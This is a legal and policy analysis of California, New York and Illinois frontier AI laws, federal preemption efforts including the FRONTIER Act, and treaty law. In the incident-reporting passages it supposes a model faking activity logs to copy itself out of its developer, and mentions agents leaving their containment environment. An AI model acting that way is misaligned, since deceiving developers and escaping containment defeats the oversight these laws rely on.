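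Like Cal OES, DIGIT may accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's. New York, unlike California, requires a developer using the federal rule to send DIGIT a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal government. If Congress created a federal office to carry out a treaty, that office could become the main recipient of incident reports while New York still received copies.

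### Rules and penalties in New York

DIGIT may also add duties by regulation, a general power that SB 53 does not give Cal OES. The amended Act lets DIGIT consider further reporting or publication requirements that serve safety and transparency, such as providing information after an incident or copies of developers' safety plans (New York State Senate, 2026). A regulation requiring developers to declare large training runs could plausibly qualify, but a right to enter a laboratory would be much harder to justify as a reporting requirement.

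By late November 2026, DFS had issued guidance on the quarterly filings but had apparently not proposed any regulations. Developers will probably have to start complying before they know what DIGIT might add.

DIGIT shares enforcement with the Attorney General. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement or correct false information in it, and can charge it for unpaid fees. A full year of those fines would cost only $365,000. (The section on fines applies to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term that the Act never defines.)

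The Attorney General can sue for much more, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Like California's, these penalties apply only to large developers, and they cover much the same violations. Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

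The amended Act gives neither office the power to subpoena documents or enter premises. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under other New York law when investigating persistent fraud or illegality, much as California's did with OpenAI. Such investigations usually start after something has gone wrong, whereas carrying out a treaty would require routine access to check declarations from companies that nobody suspects.

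### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois's law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to mandate independent safety audits of frontier models, though that description slightly overstates what the auditor does. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's requirements on safety plans and public reports, so a company could pass by faithfully following a weak plan.

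Illinois requires every large frontier developer to commission an audit each year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Illinois will also require safety plans from 2028, while California already requires them and New York will from January 2027.

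The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on company premises and take no copies. A treaty inspectorate might accept similar limits, because they let an outsider see the evidence without taking the secrets away.

The state sees less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Either can ask for access to the report, but only "with redactions". No clause entitles officials to an unredacted report, although the law's secrecy rules cover unredacted reports in their possession, which suggests that the drafters expected them to obtain some. If a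 treaty's national authority had to vouch for a Californian or Illinois company's declaration, the redacted report would help, but the auditor, not the authority, would have seen the evidence behind it.

Illinois requires developers to send incident reports within 72 hours to both the emergency agency and the Attorney General, who can sue them. California and New York both dropped direct reporting to the office that can sue while revising their bills. In Illinois, internal-use summaries go to the emergency agency. Large developers must also register with the agency every year from January 2027, give the same ownership information as in New York and pay a share of the agency's costs.

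Illinois accepts a federal rule in place of its own only if the federal rule requires equivalent independent audits as well as equivalent incident reports, which makes the test harder to meet than in California or New York. A developer that follows a qualifying federal rule is treated as complying with the whole Illinois law and need not send the state copies of its incident reports. A federal treaty office with a strong audit requirement could therefore take over most of Illinois's scheme with the state's consent.

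The Illinois law also reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state, so Chicago cannot pass its own version. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this as preemption of local regulation. Some in Washington would like the federal government to preempt state regulation in the same way.

### Utah's failed bill

Earlier in 2026, Utah considered HB 286, a frontier AI bill from Republican representative Doug Fiefia that would have required developers to publish plans for protecting the public and children. The White House sent a letter opposing it in February, and the bill died. The letter had no power to override Utah law, but the bill's failure suggests that the federal government can discourage a state law without preempting it, at least where the state's leaders belong to the president's party.

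Illinois was the third state to enact a frontier AI law of this type. When New York opened its portal in November, Chip Dispatch and The Paypers still listed California and Illinois as the only other states with one.

### The three laws compared

The table covers powers in the three Acts themselves. An attorney general may have further powers under general state law.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
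|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Cal OES | DIGIT, within DFS | Emergency agency and Attorney General |
| Threshold | More than 10^26 operations; "large" above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Incident definition | Four kinds; copied weights count only if death or injury results | Same | Same |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule | 72 hours from reasonable belief; same 24-hour rule |
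| Power to demand documents | None | None, but DIGIT can add reporting duties by regulation | Redacted audit report on request |
| Power to enter premises | None | None | None |
| Sharing with Washington | Allowed for incident reports | Allowed for incident reports and internal-use summaries | Allowed for incident reports |
| Penalty for large developers | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million per violation; $1,000 a day for registration failures | Same as New York |

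New York's office comes closest to what a national authority would need, mainly because it can write rules and share more of the information it receives. Illinois has the strongest outside check. None of the three laws provides for American or foreign officials to enter a data centre and verify a declaration.

### An example: copied weights and no injuries

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco offers its models in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it learns that an intruder has copied the weights of its most capable model. The theft has not yet injured anyone.

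None of the three laws requires the developer to report the theft to a state office, on Monday or later. Without an injury, the theft does not count as a critical safety incident, and nothing indicates that the model deceived its developer.

The theft also falls outside the remaining kind of critical safety incident, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, though the developer's lawyers might take longer to rule this one out. New York and Illinois count intangible property, and the weights could be worth more than $1 billion, but the definition also requires dangerous conduct by the model itself. A model that a human thief has just copied has not engaged in any. Without a critical safety incident, the 24-hour rule does not apply either.

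The answer could change if the model had faked its activity logs to copy itself out of the company. This might count as deception that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. If so, the developer would have to report to DIGIT and both Illinois offices by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, and to Cal OES by Tuesday 16 March.

Now suppose a human stole the weights and, at 9 a.m. on Monday 22 March, the developer learns that the thief has used them in an attack on a hospital that killed a patient. The theft is now a critical safety incident, so the developer must report it to New York and Illinois by 9 a.m. on Thursday 25 March and to California by Tuesday 6 April. If another death looks imminent, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority by Tuesday 23 March, when the thief will have had the model for at least three weeks.

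A developer could take on an earlier duty by promising in its published safety plan to notify the government of any theft of model weights. Breaking that promise could bring a penalty in California or New York, and in Illinois from 2028. All three laws require the plan to cover the security of weights and the response to critical safety incidents, but none requires this promise.

The December version of the RAISE Act would probably have required a report of the original theft. If the theft increased the risk of critical harm, New York's Attorney General and its emergency-services division would have heard about it by that first Thursday. DIGIT can add reporting requirements, so it might try to restore the duty by regulation. A developer could object that the legislature deliberately removed such thefts from the definition and that an office cannot reverse that decision.

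The federal government would be no better informed, because it has no reporting law of its own and the state offices cannot share a report they never received.

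## How far has the federal government got in overriding state AI laws?

The federal government has not yet overridden any state AI law by statute or court ruling. It has had more success with pressure. Colorado replaced its law while a federal suit against that law was pending, and Utah's frontier bill failed after the White House's letter. The proposal that would reach the California, New York and Illinois laws directly is a House bill, the FRONTIER Act. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and one of its two main authors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive.

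### Executive Order 14365

President Trump signed the order on 11 December 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) lists three objections to state laws: fifty different regimes burden companies, particularly start-ups; some states force "ideological bias" into models; and some regulate conduct beyond their borders. It calls for Congress to enact a "minimally burdensome national standard" and, until then, gives federal officials the following tasks.

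| Official | Task | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General | Set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws | 30 days |
| Secretary of Commerce | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws | 90 days |
| Secretary of Commerce | Issue a notice denying listed states part of their federal broadband money | 90 days |
| Chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Explain when federal consumer law preempts state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs | 90 days |
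| Chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Open a proceeding on a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after the Commerce list appears |
| Two White House advisers | Recommend legislation that preempts conflicting state laws | None |

The FCC's task bears most directly on the frontier laws, because these consist mostly of reporting and disclosure requirements. The advisers must not recommend preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, most data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI.

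An executive order of this kind cannot preempt state law by itself. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause places the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties above state law. A president's order instructs the executive branch, so it can direct the Attorney General to sue California, but Cal OES and California's developers do not have to obey it. A federal agency's regulation can preempt state law, but only if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. The order therefore depends on statutes that Congress passed for other purposes, and its closing provisions require officials to act "consistent with applicable law".

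The broadband threat has the same limit. The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment programme, which Congress created in 2021. The order targets the programme's "non-deployment" funds, meaning money not spent on building networks. Congress may attach conditions to grants if it states them clearly and they relate to the purpose of the grant. An official who adds a condition about AI safety reports needs authority for it in the broadband statute. A state might still give way to avoid losing the money during a long lawsuit.

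The order also told agencies to consider withholding other discretionary grants from a state with an AI law unless it signs a binding agreement not to enforce that law while the grant lasts. A state that signed would keep its statute, but a treaty partner could not count on anyone enforcing it.

### The legal theories

The order suggests that some state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states, and courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against such commerce or unduly burden it, even when Congress has not legislated. Lawyers call this doctrine the dormant Commerce Clause.

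The Supreme Court greatly weakened the argument about regulating beyond state borders in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The court rejected the claim that a state law is invalid merely because it changes how people do business elsewhere. Challengers can still use the balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits.

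SB 53 would probably pass that test. It treats Californian and outside developers alike, and preparing a safety plan and occasional reports costs little compared with training a frontier model. New York's rule that large developers must register before operating a frontier model in the state looks more burdensome, but it also applies equally to local and outside firms.

The order also suggests that existing federal regulations preempt some state laws. However, there is no federal regulation that could preempt the frontier laws. The FCC might try to write one, but Congress gave it authority over communications by wire and radio, and a developer or state could object that training a model is not communication by wire or radio.

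The FTC has gone further, voting 2 to 0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the order's instruction was based on the idea that a company deceives its customers if a state makes it alter a model's truthful answers. The proposal treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

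EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. Its argument is the stronger one. A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not have the force of law. States have enforced their own consumer-protection statutes alongside the FTC's for decades, and in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court refused to defer to a drug regulator that had merely declared state lawsuits preempted. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) notes that by the time the FTC voted, Colorado had repealed the law that the FTC's proposal used as an example. The FTC's theory would not apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither requires a model to change its answers.

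The First Amendment could cause the frontier laws more trouble. Commerce's list must include laws that may violate it by compelling developers to disclose information. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A developer could argue that SB 53's requirement to publish safety plans is similar. The confidential incident reports, which are the part a treaty would need most, seem safer because governments routinely require businesses to report accidents.

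### Colorado changes its law before a ruling

Colorado's 2024 law would have required developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It did not address frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on 9 April 2026, arguing that the law compelled speech and regulated conduct outside Colorado. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) reports that the Justice Department joined the suit with its own complaint two weeks later. The department argued that the law violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection by compelling and authorising discrimination by race and sex. Its complaint did not rely on preemption or interstate commerce.

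This was the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, according to Tech Times' *Colorado's AI Anti-Discrimination Law Is Dead Before It Ever Took Effect* (2026). SB 53 had been in force since January, but the department challenged a different law.

On 27 April a magistrate judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI law. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that both xAI and the state's attorney general had asked for the delay. The state agreed not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, which xAI had not yet filed. The judge did not decide whether the law was constitutional, though some accounts treat the delay as a federal victory.

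Colorado legislators introduced a replacement for the state's AI Act on 1 May and passed it by 57 votes to 6 in one chamber and 34 to 1 in the other. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination and mainly requires companies to tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them. National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort to replace the law partly to pressure from the Trump administration. But Colorado had already postponed the law twice, and the governor's working group had proposed a much narrower version three weeks before xAI sued, so the federal suit probably did more to speed up the change than to cause it.

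A case in Minnesota did produce a ruling, but not on preemption. xAI brought a free-speech challenge to a ban on technology that generates realistic nude images of people. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (2026), on 4 September a federal court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. At the end of November, Broadband Breakfast still listed a court ruling on the task force's or the FTC's theory as something to watch for.

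### From a moratorium to a bill

Congress can override state AI laws, which the President cannot do, and it has tried several times. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz led an effort to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Its supporters attached a version to a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. The moratorium would not have replaced the state rules with any federal duty. A later attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

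The White House published a legislative framework on 20 March 2026. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* that the framework called on Congress to preempt state laws that "impose undue burdens" but opposed a new federal rulemaking body for AI. That combination would leave the United States with few means of carrying out an AI treaty.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft that proposed federal duties in exchange for preempting state laws. For three years, it would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that "development" covered everything a developer did or directed before deployment, which would include training, testing and security.

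Critics came from both parties. The Democratic co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In a letter, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that the industry would "weaponize" the clause against state measures in court, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

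Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier part into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and introduced it on 23 July with two more members from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. The new preemption clause covers fewer subjects than the one in the June draft but has no expiry date.

### What the FRONTIER Act would create

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create a federal office that could plausibly become the national authority for an AI treaty. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write rules for developers' safety plans, keep a public register of large developers, receive incident reports and license independent verification organisations.

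The bill keeps the states' threshold of 10^26 operations but measures companies' size differently. A developer counts as large if, over the previous three years, it took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A start-up with large investments and few customers could therefore be large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. The Under Secretary may raise all these thresholds but not lower them. If better methods let companies train dangerous models with less computing, the office would have to ask Congress to lower the computing threshold.

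A frontier developer would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

The bill lists the same four kinds of incident as the state laws, but unlike them it counts stolen weights or a loss of control even if no one is hurt. The San Francisco developer whose weights an intruder copied would not have to report the theft under any of the three state laws. If the federal reporting system were in operation, the developer would have to tell the Under Secretary by 9 a.m. on Thursday 4 March, 72 hours after learning of the theft. The Hugging Face break-in would very likely count as a loss of control, since OpenAI's agents had left the environment meant to contain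 them, though the bill doesn't define the term.

The bill would require large developers to send the Under Secretary summaries of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another schedule that the office accepts. Any developer that redacted a published report would also have to give the Under Secretary the full version. State offices have no right to receive unredacted reports. Like SB 53, the bill does not require developers to declare individual training runs.

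A very large developer would have to hire a licensed verification organisation, give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and be assessed at least every six months. The assessor would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, which goes beyond Illinois's audit of compliance. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time and see the unredacted report and its supporting materials. No clause lets federal officials, or anyone they bring with them, enter a laboratory.

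### The role left to state attorneys general

Under the bill, a state attorney general could opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries that developers send to the federal government, as well as verification organisations' assessments. Opting in would also let the attorney general sue developers for up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, and seek court orders to make them comply. Cal OES and New York's DIGIT would receive none of these documents directly and would depend on their own state's attorney general to pass them on.

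Under the bill, a suit by the US Attorney General would take precedence over a state's suit over the same violation. Suppose California's attorney general notified the federal government, as the bill requires, and then sued a developer in June for hiding a theft of model weights. If the US Attorney General sued over the same violation in August, the court would have to pause California's case, which could resume only if the federal suit ended without a binding decision on the merits. If the federal government had sued first, California could not have sued the same company over the same violation while that case lasted.

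This arrangement would suit a country that must give its treaty partners a single answer about a breach, because the federal government could take over any case. But a federal government that wanted to protect a company could file a weak suit, stop the state's case and settle for little. The bill does not let a state court or attorney general object that the federal suit is inadequate.

### Section 9, clause by clause

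Section 9(a) defines three subjects: disclosure of how developers manage catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting to governments. It includes registration or approval requirements tied to catastrophic risk, so New York's register would probably fall within it.

Section 9(b) then applies ceiling preemption, barring any state or local government from adopting or enforcing a law that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" on those subjects. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the clause is "aimed at" SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

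The word "new" makes the clause less certain than that. The bill gives no date or baseline for judging what is new. California could argue that SB 53's duties are not new because they already existed when Congress acted. A developer would answer that the ban on "enforcing" state laws would have little purpose if it spared every existing one. The sponsors' summary supports the developer's reading, which is probably the better one, but Congress could easily remove the doubt by naming a date.

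If section 9(b) does displace the existing laws, it would do so before the federal system was ready. The bill does not delay preemption, but it gives the Under Secretary up to 180 days to create the channel for incident reports and large developers at least a year to publish safety plans. For up to six months, a developer might have no duty to report a theft of model weights to any government office, unless the theft threatened imminent death or injury.

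The clause also exempts companies from state duties even if they have no federal duties in their place. Section 9(d) defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, excluding those who only deploy one. A firm training a specialised biology model with 10^25 operations would fall below the federal threshold, yet California could not require it to report a catastrophic-risk incident.

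Section 9(c) preserves four areas of state power:

- Generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers. Bonta's suit against OpenAI under nuisance and unfair-competition law would probably survive.
- Rules for people and companies that deploy or use AI, including consumer, civil-rights, contract, criminal and privacy law. They may not impose substantive duties on developers about developing, training, evaluating or releasing models.
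- Laws that protect minors from harms arising from the use of AI.
- Rules for a state government's own purchase and use of AI.

Some state powers fall outside the three preempted subjects. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably stand, because they concern what employees may do, not what a developer must disclose. California's proposed power to order the shutdown of a dangerous model is a harder case. It is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, but a developer could argue that it conflicts with the federal bill's procedure for emergency orders, and a court might well agree.

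### Emergency orders and section 8(l)

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and could take effect without notice if the danger left no time to give it. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully broke one could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

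Section 8(l) makes this procedure the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a frontier developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. No other law may authorise such a restriction unless it expressly refers to section 8. A developer could go to court to stop an official who tried to impose one by other means.

The drafter of a statute implementing an AI treaty could avoid a dispute over this clause by adding one sentence that refers to section 8. Suppose the statute let a federal office halt a training run when the inspectorate warned of an impending disaster. Without that sentence, the developer would argue that the halt was unenforceable. The government could reply that an earlier Congress cannot bind a later one, and courts do sometimes apply a later statute that clearly departs from an earlier one, even if it lacks the express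 words the earlier one demanded.

A general cap on the size of training runs might not trigger section 8(l), because it would apply to every run above a set size, whether or not anyone thought disaster was near. The Secretary could not easily impose such a cap under section 8, which would require a finding about each developer's model and a renewal of the order every 90 days.

### No route to an international body

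No clause in the bill permits the Under Secretary to share reports with a foreign government or international body. The bill requires the office to limit access to reports to "personnel with a specific need to know", which most naturally means federal staff, and provides for sharing them only with state attorneys general. From January 2028, Congress and the President would also receive a yearly summary with companies' names removed.

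It is risky to treat that silence as permission to share, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An official could perhaps warn China in general terms that a model's weights had been stolen, but would need authority from an implementing statute, or perhaps from the treaty itself, to send an inspectorate the developer's report.

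The bill also leaves a gap in domestic protection, because it exempts verification organisations' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal public records law, but not incident reports. To keep incident reports confidential, developers would have to rely on the Act's general exceptions for confidential business information and national security. California and New York expressly protect these reports.

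### Trahan's revision and the next Congress

On 19 November, Trahan released an outline that would change section 9 to floor preemption, allowing states to keep laws that are more protective than the bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She has not released the full text. She would also expand incident reporting and add duties for companies that use AI to build new models, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The same report says she might proceed without Obernolte, who has not endorsed the changes.

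The table shows the likely effect on some state rules. The middle column assumes that the word "new" does not exempt existing laws. The last column is inferred by comparing the outline with the duties in the July bill.

| State rule | July bill | Trahan's outline |
|---|---|---|
| California's 15-day incident report | Falls | Falls, because 72 hours is stricter |
| California's proposed 48-hour report | Falls | Survives |
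| New York's 72-hour report, with a narrower incident definition | Falls | Probably falls |
| Illinois's yearly compliance audit | Falls | Uncertain, because the federal audit is similar |
| SB 53's whistleblower protections | Probably survive | Probably survive |

The "more protective" test is hard to apply. New York defines incidents more narrowly than the July bill, but it lets DIGIT add reporting duties. A court could compare the laws rule by rule or as a whole, and might reach different answers. The final text could instead leave the decision to the Under Secretary, which would be quicker but would let a federal official decide how much state law stays in force.

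The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will lapse. Trahan would then have to reintroduce her version. She will have a friendlier House and Senate. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and will hold the Senate by 56 to 44.

Those majorities are not enough to enact a law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. That would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House in June as sceptical of strict requirements on companies. A bill that adds duties and preserves stricter state laws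 also gives Trump less of what he asked for than the July version did.

### One rulebook or state laws?

Supporters of ceiling preemption mainly cite cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he expects preemption to bring, so the estimate depends heavily on his assumptions.

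The group's president, Matt Schruers, makes a stronger argument about contradictory requirements. At a conference on 1 December, he pointed to online-safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they can use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He added that such conflicts hurt smaller businesses most.

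That argument is much weaker for frontier AI laws than for AI laws generally. The three state laws share their thresholds and incident definitions, and most of their duties fall on large companies, which can meet all three reporting deadlines by meeting the shortest. The registers, fees and audits add work, and more states could add conflicting rules later, but so far the states have mostly copied one model with changes.

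National security is a better reason for federal rules. A stolen model can cross state and national borders within minutes, and federal agencies know far more about foreign intelligence services than a state emergency office does. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote his state's failed frontier bill, opposes broad preemption but told the same conference that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, warned in FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* that fifty different laws could leave America behind China. These are good reasons to create a federal duty and a capable federal office, but Congress could do both without removing state duties.

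The first argument for state law is that states acted and Congress did not. Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", and the July bill partly supports this, because its incident categories resemble California's, its register resembles New York's and its compliance audit resembles Illinois's. States can also revise their laws faster than Congress can. Fiefia said of the June draft's freeze that "three years is a lifetime in AI", and the July bill's clause has no end date.

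Defenders of preemption can reply that one large state then sets policy for companies and customers in other states, whose voters had no say. States can also repeat one another's mistakes. New York and Illinois both copied the rule that stolen weights count only after an injury, while a federal bill dropped it. But Congress can still correct a state's mistake by setting a higher minimum.

State laws also let state officials act when federal officials are unwilling to, a real possibility under an administration that has opposed strict duties. Industry's best objection is that state and federal enforcers can interpret the same duty differently, so a company might receive contradictory orders. To address this, the July bill would let states sue under the federal law but give the US Attorney General control of overlapping cases. Combined with a federal minimum, that could reduce conflict while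 still letting states require more.

Alan Butler, EPIC's director, proposed at the conference that Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts resolve any direct conflicts. A strong enough federal law would give companies a common standard in practice, because few states would have reason to go further. Schruers could fairly object that a federal floor would leave companies uncertain, because any state could still try to go further. With a floor, the Under Secretary would still receive a full set of federal reports, whatever else the states collected.

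## Could a treaty override state AI laws in the United States?

A treaty could override state AI laws, but rarely on its own. Arms-control treaties usually require each country to pass laws, and American courts will not enforce such an obligation against a state until Congress does so. Congress could probably pass much the same statute on frontier AI without a treaty, because its power over interstate commerce seems to cover the training and sale of large models. It would have more trouble ordering a state office such as Cal OES to carry out the statute.

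### Three kinds of international agreement

The Supremacy Clause places federal statutes and treaties above state law and requires state judges to apply them. But "treaty" has a narrower meaning in American law than in international law. A president can commit the country to an agreement with another government in three ways, and only one produces a treaty in the constitutional sense.

| Instrument | Who must approve it | Effect on state law |
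|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Overrides conflicting state law if it is self-executing, or once Congress passes an implementing statute |
| Congressional-executive agreement | Majorities in both chambers, by statute | Overrides state law as far as the statute provides |
| Sole executive agreement | Nobody but the President | Overrides state law in a few settled areas, mainly claims against foreign governments and companies |

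If every senator votes, a treaty needs 67 votes, the same number as overriding a veto. Democrats in the next Senate would again need 11 Republicans. A congressional-executive agreement needs only a majority in each chamber, plus the usual 60 senators to end debate unless Congress has agreed to special rules. Congress approved the 2020 trade agreement with Canada and Mexico this way. Senators have usually insisted on the treaty form for arms control, so they might resist if a president tried to avoid the two-thirds vote for an AI agreement with inspections.

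Congress can override an agreement by passing a later statute, however the agreement was approved. When a self-executing treaty and a federal statute conflict, American courts apply whichever came later. If that is the statute, the United States would still be in breach of the treaty.

### Missouri v. Holland (1920)

In 1913, Congress limited the season for shooting migratory birds and the number each hunter could kill. Two federal district courts held the law invalid after hearing arguments that the birds belonged to the states. The federal government then made a treaty with Great Britain, which then conducted Canada's foreign relations. The two countries agreed on closed seasons and promised to propose the necessary laws to their legislatures. Congress passed a new bird law in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing it.

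In *State of Missouri v. Ray P. Holland* (1920), the U.S. Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a treaty and the federal law that carried it out. Missouri relied on the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes answered that the Constitution gives the federal government the power to make treaties. If a treaty is valid, he wrote, "there can be no dispute about the validity of the statute" that carries it out, because Congress may pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for executing federal powers. Congress could therefore carry out a treaty with a law that it perhaps could not have passed otherwise.

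Holmes also reasoned that no state could protect the birds alone, because they had not been in Missouri the day before and might be a thousand miles away in a week. A stolen AI model could also move quickly beyond any one state's control. A treaty to prevent AI catastrophes would fit his reasoning at least as well as one to protect migratory birds.

The decision has limits. Holmes noted that the bird treaty violated no express prohibition in the Constitution, and in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) four justices wrote that no international agreement can free the government from the Bill of Rights. An AI treaty could not authorise laboratory searches that the Fourth Amendment forbids, whatever powers it gave Congress over the states.

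### Medellín v. Texas (2008)

Holland concerned a treaty that Congress had carried out. In Medellín, Congress had done nothing.

The case began with breaches of the same consular convention as LaGrand, this time involving Mexican citizens. In the Avena judgment of 2004, the International Court of Justice held that 51 named Mexicans were entitled to have American courts review their convictions and sentences, even if it was too late under state procedural rules. President George W. Bush responded in a February 2005 memorandum that the United States would comply "by having State courts give effect to the decision". The Congressional Research Service notes that his administration also withdrew from the protocol that had given the international court jurisdiction.

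José Ernesto Medellín, whom Texas had sentenced to death for murder, was one of the 51. He asked the Texas courts for the review, and they refused because he had raised the point too late under state law. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the refusal by six votes to three in *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that Avena bound the United States under international law, but held that it did not bind Texas.

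Roberts's reasoning depended on the difference between a self-executing treaty, which American courts apply directly, and one that needs an implementing statute. In the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions. Roberts read those words as a promise that the political branches would act later. If a country does not comply, the Charter's remedy is a complaint to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. He thought the Senate would hardly have kept the option of vetoing enforcement if it had expected American judges to enforce the decisions automatically. Nobody in the case could name a country whose courts treated the international court's decisions as binding.

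Bush's memorandum did not change the result. Roberts called the President's interest in honouring the judgment "plainly compelling", but held that only Congress can turn a treaty of this kind into domestic law. In a footnote, however, the majority agreed with the dissenters that a president acting under a ratified treaty might sometimes be able to set aside state law.

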